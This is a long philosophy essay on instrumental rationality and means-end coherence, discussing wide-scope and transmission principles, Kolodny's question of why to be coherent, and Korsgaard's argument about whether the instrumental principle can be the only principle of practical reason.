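> *Transmission principle:* If you ought to do E, and M is necessary for E, you ought to do M.

The exam candidate cannot use this principle to justify cheating unless he already ought to pass. If he could pass only by cheating, that is a strong reason to deny that he ought to pass. In general, a terrible means counts against the end, so the principle doesn't often lead to terrible conclusions.

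But the principle doesn't apply to many people who are plainly incoherent. Way mentions a man who decides, against his better judgment, to have an affair with his neighbour's wife. It isn't true that he ought to, so the principle requires nothing of him regarding means. Yet if he keeps his intention and takes no steps towards the affair, he is as incoherent as the thesis writer.

The transmission principle also has trouble with ends that are merely permissible. Suppose that the beach and the mountains are equally worth visiting and you can visit only one. You choose the beach but don't intend to take the only road there. That is irrational, but it was never true that you ought to go to the beach, so the principle cannot explain why. White (2020), in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, raises the same problem for accounts that derive reasons for means directly from the reasons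 for the end. Schroeder has suggested that an intention might break the tie, so that you ought to go to the beach once you have chosen it. Critics, including Broome, deny that intentions create reasons in this way, and the suggestion doesn't solve the problem in the affair example.

The transmission principle may also be false. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986) described Professor Procrastinate, who has been asked to review a book and ought to do so. He can review it only if he accepts the commission, but if he does, he is very unlikely to write anything. Many people think he ought to decline, although accepting is necessary for something he ought to do.

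Benjamin Kiesewetter replies that, on this verdict, Procrastinate cannot do everything he ought to do, since he ought to accept and write the review and also ought to decline. Kiesewetter is right that this is a drawback, but an editor who knew Procrastinate would still hope that he declined. The wide-scope principle avoids the dispute. It implies that Procrastinate is incoherent if he intends to write the review and knows that he must accept first, but doesn't intend to accept. He can coherently decline if he doesn't intend to write it.

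The transmission principle also needs some other source for the first "ought", which matters for whether an instrumentalist can accept it.

### What she ought to do by her own lights

In Schroeder's *Means-end coherence, stringency, and subjective reasons* (2009), the simple principle returns with a different sense of "ought":

> *Subjective principle:* If you intend E and believe M necessary for it, then, relative to your beliefs, you ought to do M.

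This subjective sense of "ought" has some independent support. It seems natural to say that Williams's man with the bottle of petrol ought, relative to his beliefs, to drink from it. The subjective "ought" also extends the transmission principle to people who are wrong about their ends. If someone believes, even wrongly, that she ought to achieve an end, and believes that a certain means is necessary, then she ought, relative to her beliefs, to take that means.

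But the exam candidate may have no false beliefs. He may know exactly what cheating involves and believe that he ought not to do it. Then it's hard to see why he ought to cheat, even relative to his beliefs. The subjective principle could avoid this problem if intending an end always involved believing that one ought to pursue it, but the case of the rum buyers seems to show that people can intend an end without believing this.

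### The four principles and the thesis

Applied to the thesis writer, the four principles come out as follows.

| Principle | What it implies for her | Does she satisfy it by giving up the thesis? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | She ought to write every day. | No. It merely stops applying to her. |
| Wide-scope | She ought not to keep her intention and her belief without intending to write. | Yes. |
| Transmission | She ought to write if she ought to finish by June. Otherwise it implies nothing. | No. If she ought to finish, she still ought to write. |
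| Subjective | Relative to her beliefs, she ought to write every day. | No. It merely stops applying to her. |

The wide-scope principle applies to people whatever their ends are, and the student complies with it whether she starts writing or abandons the thesis. Kolodny and Brunero find it intuitive that a person satisfies some requirement by escaping means-end incoherence, however she does it. This intuition favours the wide-scope principle, despite the difficulties over its "ought".

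On the wide-scope reading, an agent can satisfy the means-end requirement by dropping its end. The student is no longer means-end incoherent if she gives up her thesis, and neither is the hotel guest if she stops intending to escape and stays on the bed. Anyone who still calls the guest irrational must appeal to another principle, such as a rule against abandoning intentions arbitrarily or a requirement to care whether she lives.

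## Is there always a reason to be means-end coherent?

The thesis writer might accept that she is means-end incoherent and that rationality forbids this, and still ask what reason she has to do anything about it.

She may have a reason to finish the thesis, such as that the doctorate would get her a job, or a reason to drop it, such as that it is making her ill. These are reasons for or against particular intentions, and she would have them even if she were perfectly coherent. In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), Niko Kolodny asked for a reason to be coherent as such, which would have to apply to her in this case whether or not her thesis is worth finishing.

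Kolodny and Brunero, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, point out that a reason to have a disposition need not be a reason to act on it every time. A person may have good reason to be someone who answers letters promptly, but no reason to answer a swindler's letter. Similarly, even if coherent people get more done, they may not have a reason to be coherent in every case. Kolodny has also doubted that a tendency towards coherence makes people more likely to do what they have reason to do. The student, for example, could become coherent by dropping a thesis she has every reason to finish.

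A reason to be coherent would also be an unusual reason. It would have to apply to both beliefs and intentions, although reasons for a belief are normally evidence that it is true, and reasons for an intention normally concern what is good about the action. It would also resemble the billionaire's prize for intending to drink a toxin, because it would favour an attitude without showing that the attitude is correct. Some philosophers deny that considerations like the prize are reasons at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on structural rationality, philosophers who do count them as reasons usually agree that they don't affect whether an attitude is rational.

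### A fault in one of her attitudes

Kolodny, Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord have argued, in different ways, that we can explain what is wrong with incoherence without appealing to any special reason to be coherent. On their view, an incoherent person always has some attitude that her reasons forbid, or lacks one that they require. Suppose the madman intends to start his nuclear war but doesn't intend to press the button. A value-based theorist can say that his mistake was intending to start a war.

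Kolodny's question would lose its force if every case were like this, since nobody needs a further reason to do what she already has reason to do. But sometimes nothing is wrong with the end. Suppose a shopper who needs one can of beans finds two equally good cans on the shelf and decides to take the left one. She believes she will get it only if she now intends to reach to the left, but she doesn't intend to. Her belief is true, and she is free to intend to take the left can. She is also free not to intend to reach for it, because she has no duty to take that can. None of her attitudes is a mistake on its own, but together they are incoherent.

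Kolodny and Lord suggest that her decision changes her reasons, so that she now ought to reach to the left. This is close to Schroeder's proposal about the beach and the mountains, and it faces the same objection that people cannot create reasons just by deciding. Kiesewetter suggests instead that keeping an intention she won't carry out makes her liable to waste time and effort. This seems more promising, although choosing a can of beans takes very little effort.

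Kolodny and Brunero set out another version of the approach, which compares combinations of intentions instead of judging each intention separately. For the shopper, it runs roughly as follows.

1. She doesn't intend to reach to the left, so she ought to believe that she doesn't.
2. She also ought to believe that she will get the left can only if she intends to reach for it. So she ought to believe that she won't get it.
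3. If so, she has no reason to intend to get it, because the intention is pointless.
4. There is always some reason against having an intention, if only the trouble of keeping it in mind.
5. So it is better for her to have neither intention than to intend to get the left can without intending to reach for it.

This argument implies only that there is always something better than being incoherent. It doesn't imply that she ought to have neither intention, since reaching for the can may be just as good. The first step is the weakest, because people often fail to notice what they don't intend, and it's unclear that they always ought to notice.

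Even if the argument works, it doesn't explain why a person seems to get something right by escaping incoherence in the wrong way. Suppose the student ought to intend to finish her thesis and to intend to write, but she abandons the thesis. She becomes coherent, although she lacks both intentions. A defender might say that she has at least done something necessary for having the right attitudes. In the same way, posting a letter requires either posting it or burning it, so someone who ought to post a letter but burns it has done something necessary for posting it. But having the right attitudes also requires that the student either intend to write or remain incoherent, so by this reasoning she would get something right by remaining incoherent.

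### Reasons against the combination

Other philosophers have tried to give Kolodny the reason he asked for. Jonathan Way points to the mental effort a person wastes by intending an end without intending the means. While the student intends to finish by June, she keeps track of her progress and stays ready to take steps towards finishing, and this is useless if she never writes.

But other reasons can outweigh the reason to avoid wasted effort. If the student enjoys planning her thesis, the pleasure may matter more to her than the effort she wastes, but she is just as incoherent. Broome raised the same problem for any account that offers only *a* reason to be coherent.

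Michael Bratman, a philosopher known for his work on intention and planning, thinks people have a reason to govern themselves, just as they have a reason to care for their children. He also thinks that being coherent is part of governing oneself. The student fails to govern herself every time she is incoherent, so Bratman can explain what reason she has to be coherent in this particular case. An appeal to useful habits does not explain this.

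But it isn't clear that Bratman's reason applies to everyone who is incoherent. Setiya's smoker, who cannot give up his end, can become coherent only by intending to buy cigarettes. Bratman doesn't want to conclude that the smoker has a reason to intend this, so he suggests that the reason to govern oneself doesn't apply when a person cannot change the relevant attitudes. Brunero and Kiesewetter have both challenged this reply. If Bratman is right about the smoker, a person can be means-end incoherent without having the reason Bratman identifies to be coherent.

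In *Fitting Things Together* (2021), Alex Worsnip argues that facts about coherence are reasons to deliberate in a certain way. When the student deliberates, she can consider writing every day or giving up the June deadline. She should not treat it as an option to keep the deadline while believing that meeting it requires daily writing she does not intend to do. Worsnip holds that it is simply fitting to treat incoherent combinations as off-limits.

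This proposal avoids comparing coherence to a prize, since the reason bears directly on how to deliberate. Kiesewetter criticised it in a 2023 review of Worsnip's book. One worry is that the student may have drifted into incoherence and not be deliberating at all. A reason to exclude an option from deliberation doesn't obviously give her a reason to start deliberating. The appeal to what is fitting may also seem too close to what it is meant to explain.

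Some philosophers accept that there is no further explanation and hold that people have reason to be coherent for its own sake. They compare this with H. A. Prichard's 1912 view that moral duties need no justification from outside morality. Brunero replies that the authority of coherence isn't self-evident in the way Prichard took moral duties to be. Kolodny thinks that caring about coherence for its own sake would be a kind of fetishism.

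### Is the authority only apparent?

Kolodny concluded that there is not always a reason to be coherent, and he tried to explain why there seems to be. On his *transparency account*, when a friend tells the student that it would be irrational not to write, the friend is pointing out that the student already believes she has conclusive reason to write. The pressure she feels comes from that belief. Since the belief may be false, the requirement to be coherent has only apparent authority.

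The account fits people who act against their own judgment, but it needs a further step to cover means-end incoherence, because the student may have no view about whether she ought to write. Kolodny and Brunero consider adding that an incoherent person can usually tell that something has to change, so she ought to form a view about what that is. Rationality would then require her to act on that view, even if it's mistaken.

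They also give a case that resists this treatment. A woman intends to kill her boss and believes that she must poison the office coffee to do it, but she doesn't yet intend to poison it. She knows that she ought to give up the plan, but instead she decides to poison the coffee. She has gone against her reasons and her own judgment about them, yet she seems to satisfy some requirement that she violated before. If so, that requirement isn't to follow one's beliefs about reasons.

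Criticism of other people raises another difficulty. Bridges (2009), in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency*, argues that Kolodny fails to explain why rationality appears to have authority. When we call a stranger irrational, we seem to be making a serious criticism from our own point of view, which is hard to explain by what the stranger believes about his reasons.

A related view appeals to the reasons a person would have if her beliefs were true. Way once argued that this preserves a kind of authority, since someone who thinks there are no normative truths must also deny truths about what people would have reason to do. Kiesewetter objects that this is authority only in a technical sense. Williams's man would have reason to drink if the bottle held gin, but that doesn't seem to give him actual reason to drink the petrol.

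### Raz and the myth of instrumental rationality

In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) argues that reasons to take means don't depend on the ends people have. He imagines a mother, Annabel, who cares only about her career and not about feeding her two-year-old. She has reason to feed the child and therefore reason to buy food, even though feeding the child isn't one of her ends. Like Darwall, Raz also denies that adopting an end gives anyone a reason to take the means to it.

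But Raz accepts that people who ignore the means to their ends are irrational. Developing a suggestion of Bratman's, he attributes this to a fault in their capacity to respond to what they take to be reasons. He compares it with other faults in deliberation, such as dithering, constantly changing one's mind and refusing to reconsider. Wallace (2005), *Comment on Raz*, interprets Raz's view as combining reasons to facilitate worthwhile ends with certain virtues of agency, which generally help people achieve what they set out to do.

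The "myth" is that there is a distinct kind of rationality concerned with means and ends. Raz argues against it with the example of a teacher who believes he ought to care about teaching well but doesn't. The teacher is weak-willed about his ends. If he does care, and believes he must write detailed comments on essays to teach well, but doesn't write them, he is weak-willed about means. Raz thinks both cases involve the same weakness.

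The comparison is less convincing for the rum buyers. They don't believe they ought to buy rum, so ignoring the only open shop doesn't go against their own judgment about what is worth doing. Raz could say that they are dithering, or that some other capacity has failed. But the obvious explanation for why their inaction counts as a malfunction at all is that they intend to buy rum and won't take the means.

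Raz's view also makes it hard to see why incoherence calls for a response. A working capacity is valuable in general, but using it well may not be valuable on every occasion. An optician can tell a man that his eyesight is poor without implying that he has any reason to see more clearly at that moment. But a friend who points out the student's incoherence seems to be telling her that something should change now.

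### The belief-based account

Gilbert Harman, Setiya and others think the fault lies in the person's beliefs. Philosophers call this view *cognitivism* about instrumental rationality. In its strongest form, it starts from the claim that anyone who intends to do something believes that she will do it. If so, the student has the first two of these beliefs, and the third follows from them:

1. I will finish by June.
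2. I will finish by June only if I intend to write every day.
3. I intend to write every day.

Under a familiar requirement on beliefs, a person can't rationally believe that she will finish a task, and that a certain means is necessary for finishing it, without also believing that she will take that means. If she gives up the belief that the means is necessary, she is no longer means-end incoherent. The same is true if she gives up the belief that she will finish, because intending to finish involves believing that she will, so she no longer has that intention.

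Accepting the third belief is more complicated, because she could believe that she intends to write without intending to. The cognitivist could claim that such beliefs are always true, but people make mistakes about their own minds. Setiya argues instead that a false belief of this kind is irrational. This needs a special explanation, because false beliefs aren't usually incoherent.

Bratman's example of an absent-minded cyclist counts against the argument's starting point. A man intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home, but he knows he tends to go on autopilot on his bicycle and ride past. He intends to stop without believing that he will. Suppose he also thinks he will get to the shop only if he intends, before setting off, to take a different road, and he doesn't intend this. He seems as incoherent as the student, but he lacks the first belief, so the argument doesn't apply to him.

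Wallace's version requires only that a person believe it possible that she will do what she intends. The cyclist believes this. His beliefs conflict if he notices that he doesn't intend to take the other road and thinks that he therefore cannot reach the shop, but he may not notice that he lacks this intention. Even the weaker claim about intention is open to doubt. Richard Holton discusses a man, from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention*, who is certain that he will break down under torture but is determined not to. Holton thinks this combination is possible, though it may be irrational.

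The weaker version also has trouble explaining why conflicting plans are incoherent. A person who intends to go to tonight's game and also intends not to go is incoherent, but they can consistently believe both that going is possible and that staying away is possible.

If cognitivism succeeded, we would still face Kolodny's question about beliefs, since it isn't obvious that people always have a reason to make their beliefs consistent. For example, an author may believe every claim in her book and also reasonably believe that the book contains a mistake. These beliefs cannot all be true, but there may be no particular one that she ought to give up.

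### Guaranteed failure

In *Instrumental Rationality: The Normativity of Means-End Coherence* (2020), Brunero explores an explanation that doesn't depend on any claim about what people believe when they intend something. A belief succeeds if it is true, and an intention succeeds if the person carries it out. The student believes that she will finish only if she now intends to write, but she doesn't intend to write. If her belief is true, she won't finish, and her intention to finish will fail. If she does finish, her belief was false. So her incoherence guarantees that either her belief or her intention will fail.

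This covers both the cyclist, whatever he expects to do, and the shopper, even though either can is as good as the other. Julian Fink has since defended a similar explanation of coherence in general, as have Samuel Fullhart and Camilo Martinez. These explanations are more ambitious, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the case of someone who believes that she ought to exercise but doesn't intend to. Her belief can be true even if she never exercises, so it's not clear that any of her attitudes must fail.

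Brunero's explanation seems the clearest account of what is wrong with means-end incoherence, but it doesn't show that everyone has a reason to avoid it. If Jo intends to kill Jay but won't pick up the cleaver, it is best that her intention fails. It isn't obvious that she has any reason to prevent attitudes like these from failing.

### Sylvan's case against means and ends

Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, accepts that rationality includes basic norms of coherence but denies that means-end coherence is one of them. When someone builds a toy house out of blocks for fun, laying a block is part of building the house rather than a means to it, while buying the blocks is a precondition. Similarly, when a person knocks before entering a friend's room, knocking is what respecting the friend's privacy amounts to on that occasion. She need not be trying to promote respect for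 privacy as a result. Sylvan thinks the smaller intention in such cases is rational because it expresses how the person values some larger activity, or something for whose sake she acts.

Sylvan adds that people who treat their own actions purely as means become alienated from them, as a factory worker may be if he works only for the pay. On this view, a genuine requirement of rationality would not require alienation.

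The first argument depends on a narrow sense of "means". The student is incoherent whether writing is a means to finishing her thesis or part of finishing it, and she can ask Kolodny's question either way. The point about alienation is more interesting but seems too strong. A man who queues at a pharmacy only to get his medicine is not obviously less than fully rational. Sylvan could say that the man sees queuing as part of looking after himself. But that would be true of most sensible errands, so it would be hard to find anyone whose intention is purely instrumental.

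### What remains of the instrumentalist's principle

Kiesewetter and Worsnip disagree about whether there are reasons to be coherent, but they agree in their 2023 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that every position faces serious difficulties. Lisa Bastian calls coherence an "imperfect duty" in the title of a 2025 article. In ethics, an imperfect duty, such as the duty to help people in need, leaves some freedom about when and how to fulfil it. If coherence is like this, we may not need to find a reason that applies in every case. But the student could then ask why she should be coherent today rather than at some other time.

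The instrumental principle is the only one that instrumentalists keep, and some explanations of its authority don't suit them, though this doesn't make instrumentalism false. If Kolodny, Kiesewetter and Lord can explain incoherence by reasons for particular attitudes, the principle isn't a basic norm. If the belief-based account is right, it isn't a distinctively practical norm. Bratman preserves its authority by adding a reason for self-governance, which strict instrumentalists must either reject or somehow derive from people's ends.

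An instrumentalist may say that incoherence is irrational but that people may have no reason to avoid it. That position is consistent, but it weakens a familiar argument against the claim that morality binds everyone. Instrumentalists often ask what reason a selfish man has to do what morality requires if he doesn't care about it. If the lack of an answer counts against morality's authority, the lack of an answer to the student's question about coherence counts against the instrumental principle in the same way.

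## Can the instrumental principle be the only principle of practical reason?

Most philosophers who argue about instrumentalism take the instrumental principle for granted and ask whether reason requires anything more, such as prudence or morality. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997, reprinted in 2008), Christine Korsgaard asked what gives the instrumental principle its authority. She concluded that reason cannot require people to take the means to their ends unless it also requires them to have some ends. If she is right, an instrumentalist who rejects every other principle must also give up the instrumental principle.

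### Mistakes and true irrationality

Korsgaard's argument relies on a distinction between making a mistake and being irrational. *The Myth of Egoism* (Korsgaard 1999) describes a woman who adds dry vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar, thinking it is vodka. Like Williams's man with the bottle of petrol, she is wrong about what is in the glass, but her action makes sense given what she believes, and there is nothing wrong with her will. Korsgaard reserves the term *true practical irrationality* for actions that violate a principle of practical reason even given the agent's own beliefs. The thesis writer is irrational in this sense, because she has all the facts right.

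Some philosophers and social scientists think that people who see that an action will promote their ends are reliably moved to do it, so anyone who doesn't take the means either doesn't really want the end or has miscalculated. Korsgaard objects that this turns "ought" into a prediction. Telling a man with a bad tooth that he ought to see a dentist would mean only that he would go if he understood what going would do for him. It would be like saying that someone who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now. If she isn't, something unexpected has happened, but she hasn't violated a principle of reason.

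Korsgaard adds that many accurate generalisations about what moves people are not principles of reason. Even if people reliably cried and stamped their feet when someone criticised them, we wouldn't conclude that reason requires them to.

Atheist Ethicist's *Korsgaard 03* (2018), a blog post that takes a desire-based view, accepts that the instrumental principle is not a guide. It treats the principle as a description of how desires select actions and denies that people need it for anything else. This is consistent, but it isn't instrumentalism, because it doesn't require anything of anyone.

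### Howard and the needles

Korsgaard's own example is Howard, who refuses medical treatment he needs only because he is afraid of needles. Most people would call him irrational. But if his strongest desire determines his end, and prudence is not a requirement of reason, then Korsgaard says, in a passage the blog post quotes, that we must conclude that "fear determines what Howard's preferred end is" and that he isn't irrational. On this view, his end is to avoid needles, and refusing the treatment is an excellent means to it.

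Atheist Ethicist replies that Howard's fear gives him a reason to avoid needles, but no reason to be afraid of them. The fear frustrates his other desires, which give him a reason to get rid of it, perhaps through therapy. This is a fair criticism of Howard for keeping his fear, but it is not a criticism of his refusal of the needle today.

Now suppose that Howard has decided to have the treatment. He travels to the clinic still intending to go through with it, but when the nurse comes in, he won't roll up his sleeve. He is failing to do what he decided to do, and saying that he should have had therapy doesn't describe this failure. Yet if his end is whatever moves him most at each moment, his end changed when the nurse came in, and he hasn't failed at anything.

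### The argument in steps

Korsgaard's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A principle can guide a person only if she could violate it.
2. If a person's end is whatever she in fact pursues, she can never knowingly fail to take the means to it, so she cannot violate the instrumental principle.
3. So if the principle is to guide her, her end must be something she holds herself to, and not just the object of her strongest desire.
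4. She can hold herself to an end only if she sees a reason to pursue it.
5. She can see a reason to pursue it only if there are principles about which ends to pursue.
6. So the instrumental principle can guide people only if it is not the only principle of practical reason.

*The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* therefore describes the familiar view that it is the only one as incoherent.

The first step comes from Kant, who thought that imperatives are addressed to beings who don't always do what they see to be good. It requires only that a violation be possible. In *Introduction*, which opens the book where Korsgaard's paper first appeared, Cullity and Gaut (1997) point out that wanting an end without wanting what one rationally believes to be the best means would be irrational even if nobody had ever done it. Some of Korsgaard's opponents also accept this requirement. *Against All Reason?*,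 for instance, holds that any instrumental norm must be one that people could violate, although it concludes that reason contains no such norm.

Many instrumentalists can also accept the second and third steps, because they identify a person's ends with what she intends rather than with what she is pursuing. The thesis writer still intends to finish by June while she watches television, so she has an end she is failing to pursue. The argument then depends on whether someone who intends an end must also see a reason for it.

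### Willing an end

Korsgaard rejects two explanations of why the instrumental principle has authority. She argues that empiricists in Hume's tradition can explain how thoughts about means motivate people, but not how the principle guides them. Rationalists treat the principle as a truth that people recognise, and in her view they cannot explain how recognising it would motivate anyone. Her own explanation starts from what it is to will an end.

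On Korsgaard's account, to will an end is to commit oneself to bringing it about, which a person can do only by using means. She calls the instrumental principle an instruction for willing: to will an end rather than merely wish for it, you must determine yourself to take the means. She compares the principle to the rules of English grammar, which describe what people do insofar as they are speaking English. These rules are also instructions, because speakers can get them wrong.

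Korsgaard uses this account to explain addiction. On the view she opposes, an addict takes heroin because his addiction has clouded his judgment about what he really wants. She thinks he may understand perfectly well that he has good reason not to take it, but that his addiction makes it hard or impossible to act on that reason. If he tells himself that just this once it will do no harm, he is covering up a failure of self-control, much as people who act on a post-hypnotic suggestion tend to make up a plausible reason for what they did. Her explanation fits Howard too, since his fear need not have confused him about his health.

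But if willing an end consists in determining oneself to take the means, it seems that Howard no longer wills the treatment when he refuses the needle, so he hasn't violated the instrumental principle. Korsgaard then has the same problem as the people she criticises. Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, answers that conforming to the principle is part of what willing is, but that not every attempt at willing meets this standard. Someone who garbles a sentence is still speaking English, only badly, and Howard is similarly willing his treatment badly. This seems a reasonable answer, provided that something about Howard makes it true that he is still trying to will the treatment. The obvious candidate is his intention to have it.

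### Ends that people think are bad

Korsgaard supports the fourth step by pointing to the difficulty of staying committed to an end when other desires distract us. She thinks a person in this position needs something to say to herself about why she is carrying on, "something better, moreover, than the fact that this is what I wanted yesterday".

Wallace agrees that willing is more than desiring, but denies that it requires approval of the end. Suppose a man in a spiteful mood resolves to burn all his roommate's books. He doesn't think this is the best thing to do, and he may not think it is good in any way. He still has an end that he could fail to achieve, for instance by overlooking the cookbooks in the kitchen. As he carries the books outside, he can tell himself that he has resolved to do this. That is more than a report of what he wanted yesterday, but it doesn't justify burning the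 books.

Korsgaard had considered a similar case, that of a "heroic existentialist" who binds himself to an end by a bare act of will, without supposing that it is independently good. She seems to doubt that this is possible, but she says that such a person has at least endorsed his end and to that extent sees it as something he has reason to pursue. Wallace asks why he must see it that way, and the man with the books apparently doesn't.

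Even if Korsgaard were right about the existentialist, the example wouldn't help her argument much. The existentialist's only principle about ends would be that people have reason to pursue whatever they choose, which supports copying out the telephone directory as much as curing the sick. This principle would also bring back bootstrapping, since Jo could give herself a reason to kill Jay by choosing to.

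Wallace compares intention with belief. G. E. Moore noticed that it is paradoxical to say "It's raining, but I don't believe it". But it isn't paradoxical to say "I really ought to work, but I'm going to watch television". Believing something commits a person to its truth, but intending to do something doesn't seem to commit her to its being good.

Wallace concedes that Korsgaard is right about plans for the more distant future. If someone thinks it would be best to spend next Saturday reading admissions files, she can hardly plan to stay at home and watch the game, because she will be hoping not to. A person who saw nothing good in any of her ends might buy rum at midnight, but would probably not finish a thesis. This supports a weaker version of the fourth step, that people must usually see some value in an end to pursue it for long.

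The weaker version doesn't get Korsgaard to the fifth step, because people can believe they have reasons that they don't have. A man may keep to a strict diet for years because he thinks astrology supports it. His belief keeps him committed to his end, although no principle of reason supports it. An instrumentalist could coherently say that everyone who thinks some ends are worth having for their own sake makes a similar error, though this is uncomfortable to say about oneself.

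### Whether desires can supply the reasons

A desire-based theorist can agree that people have reasons for their ends and say that their desires supply those reasons. In *What's Special about Humeanism*, Hubin distinguishes the desire-based claim about where reasons come from from the claim that reasons transmit from ends to means. He can agree with Korsgaard that the transmission claim needs another principle alongside it. He wasn't replying to her 1997 argument, and he sets aside the complaint that Humean rationality is not properly normative, but the desire-based claim is the kind of principle that the fifth step of her argument requires.

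Hubin thinks it is uncontroversial that a reason for an end transmits to the means, as long as we describe the end fully. Suppose that a man longs for the respect of his estranged brother, and a psychosurgeon offers to operate on the brother's brain so that he feels it. The man may have no reason at all to accept, so he seems to have a reason for an end but none for the means. Hubin answers that the man never had a reason to bring about surgically induced respect, since he wants respect that comes about in one of the usual ways, such as by his earning it. If Hubin is right, Humeans and Kantians can agree about transmission and disagree only about where reasons come from.

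Hubin's account also shows how Howard could fall short of a standard without making any judgment about what is worth pursuing. Hubin holds that to value something is to be in a state that *typically* moves a person to pursue it, so Howard can value his health and still not be moved to protect it this afternoon. He can't dismiss criticism for this by saying that he doesn't care about his health, because he does care. Someone who is indifferent to morality can dismiss moral criticism in this way, and Hubin thinks this difference is what makes the Humean charge of irrationality special.

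Korsgaard argues that people have reason to take the means to an end because they will the end, not because they want it. A person with a duty to stay healthy has a reason to exercise whether or not he wants to be healthy. If he has no reason to will an end, he has no reason to take the means to it, however much he wants the end.

She considers the objection that desire must matter, because someone who finds the means so repugnant that he stops wanting the end doesn't have to take them. She answers that what a person wills is always an action for the sake of an end, such as exercising in order to be healthy. Wanting health may prompt him to consider exercising, but he has a reason to exercise only once he makes health his end. In *The Kantian's Desire*, Pendlebury defends the related view that desires may originate outside reason, but reason gives them their importance in deliberation.

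This is unlikely to persuade a desire-based theorist. She denies that anyone has duties that provide reasons regardless of their desires, so the example of the duty to stay healthy assumes what she rejects. She can also admit that her claim about desires is itself a principle about ends, and that strictly speaking she therefore accepts Korsgaard's conclusion. This does little damage to her view, because there is no particular end that her principle requires everyone to have.

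### From required ends to moral ends

Korsgaard wants to show that morality binds everyone, but a principle about ends need not have anything to do with morality. She fills this gap with an argument she finds in Kant, outlined below, which moves from the value of an end back to the value of the person who chose it.

1. When people choose an end, they take it to be objectively good.
2. Most ends are not good in themselves. They are good because someone has rationally chosen them.
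3. So people must treat their own power of rational choice, which Kant called *humanity*, as the source of this value, and therefore as valuable in itself.
4. Everyone else has the same power, so people must treat everyone's humanity as an end in itself.

The opening premise is a stronger version of the claim that Wallace rejects. Korsgaard defends it by arguing that people guided by reason pursue objectively good ends, and that whenever people act, they take themselves to be guided by reason. But the premise implies that anyone who says he doesn't care whether his end is bad must be confused or lying, perhaps to himself. On a simpler description, he may see his end as good in some way but not objectively good, as a thief might see the money he steals, or he may not think of it as good at all.

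It is also doubtful that whatever makes other things valuable must itself be valuable. An illness makes a medicine valuable, but there is nothing good about the illness. Korsgaard may not need this inference, however. According to *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, she thinks the good of choosing autonomously is closely connected with what makes something an autonomous choice. But this would have to be true of everyone's choices, including the book-burner's.

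*How We Can Be Free* gives a more direct argument. Kant thought the authority of hypothetical imperatives was easy to explain and that only the categorical imperative needed a special proof, which he called a deduction. Korsgaard thinks he was wrong to treat them differently, because both come from the nature of action. To act is to be the cause of something. Taking the means to one's ends makes one effective, as a cause must be, and acting on a principle one has chosen for oneself makes the effects one's own. *Critical Notice of Christine M. Korsgaard Self-Constitution* attributes much the same analysis to her 2009 book, which describes acting as making oneself the cause of an end.

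Even so, a selfish man can choose the principle of looking after himself and carry it out effectively. Korsgaard accepts that a further step is needed, from acting on principles of one's own to acting on principles one would accept as laws for anyone in the same circumstances. Kant came to think that nobody can autonomously will a principle that puts self-love before morality. But the selfish man would dispute this, so it needs an argument.

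Kant thought that a being could reason perfectly well about means without being subject to morality. In a footnote in his book on religion, he describes a being that calculates how to get the greatest sum of what it wants and never suspects that there is a moral law. Korsgaard thinks he should have ruled this out. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* defends Kant's theory of hypothetical imperatives, and instrumentalists can side with Kant on this point.

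### Why be an agent?

Niko Kolodny and Robert Shaver object that one lapse does not destroy a person's agency. The thesis writer who doesn't write still cooks dinner and catches the bus, so she is plainly an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a weaker suggestion, that only some tendency towards instrumental rationality is part of what it is to act. This is easier to believe, but the thesis writer can have that tendency and still be incoherent today.

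Korsgaard could reply that the standard applies to each attempt at willing, just as a single sentence can be ungrammatical even if the speaker's English is generally good. This explains why today's lapse is a defect, but not what reason the student has to avoid it. Kolodny asked the same question about coherence in general.

In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), David Enoch put a similar question to all *constitutivists*, the philosophers who derive norms from the nature of agency. Even if nobody counts as an agent without following certain principles, someone could say she is happy to be a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but doesn't follow them. Chess also has a built-in aim, but this doesn't give anyone a reason to play it. Korsgaard can't easily dismiss the question as confused, because in *The Sources of Normativity* she treats "Why should I be moral?" as a serious question that calls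 for a philosophical answer, and "Why should I be an agent?" looks just as serious.

Constitutivists usually reply that people can't opt out of being agents as they can opt out of playing chess. Anyone who asks whether to be an agent is already deliberating, as agents do. Korsgaard illustrates the point with a case in which you know that an electronic device in your brain will determine all your thoughts today. You decide to work, then realise that the device made you decide this. You rebel by going shopping instead, then realise that it made you do that too. Trying to outguess the device can't help you decide what to do, so you have to ignore it and make up your mind. Korsgaard thinks that doubts about whether we are really active similarly can't affect what we do.

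Enoch's supporters can respond that being stuck in a game doesn't give anyone a reason to play it well. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess every day may not care whether he wins. Constitutivists will say that the prisoner can assess chess from outside the game, whereas nobody can assess agency without exercising it.

The constitutivist reply works better for the instrumental principle than for morality. It would be odd to ask for a reason to take the means to one's ends without being prepared to act on the answer. But people can apparently deliberate well without accepting any moral requirement, as Hume's sensible knave does when he decides whom to cheat.

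### What an instrumentalist can keep

Korsgaard does refute the common view that a person's end is whatever she most strongly desires when she acts, and that rationality requires her to take the means to it. If the first claim were true, she could never violate the requirement. Korsgaard used the same point in reading Hume as a sceptic. It also applies to anyone who infers people's ends entirely from their behaviour.

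Instrumentalism about coherence survives if the instrumental principle is wide-scope, meaning that it requires people either to take the means to their ends or to give up those ends. People can violate this principle because they can still intend an end after they stop being willing to act on it. The principle applies to the man burning his roommate's books even if he sees no reason to burn them. Since he can comply by giving up his end, an instrumentalist can agree with Korsgaard that means are required only if ends are, but deny that any ends are required.

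The desire-based theory also survives, provided its defenders admit they need a principle about ends as well as one about means. Cullity and Gaut make the related point that even if the instrumental norm binds everybody, which is a separate difficulty for Humeans, the reasons it provides can still depend on what each person is actually motivated to pursue.

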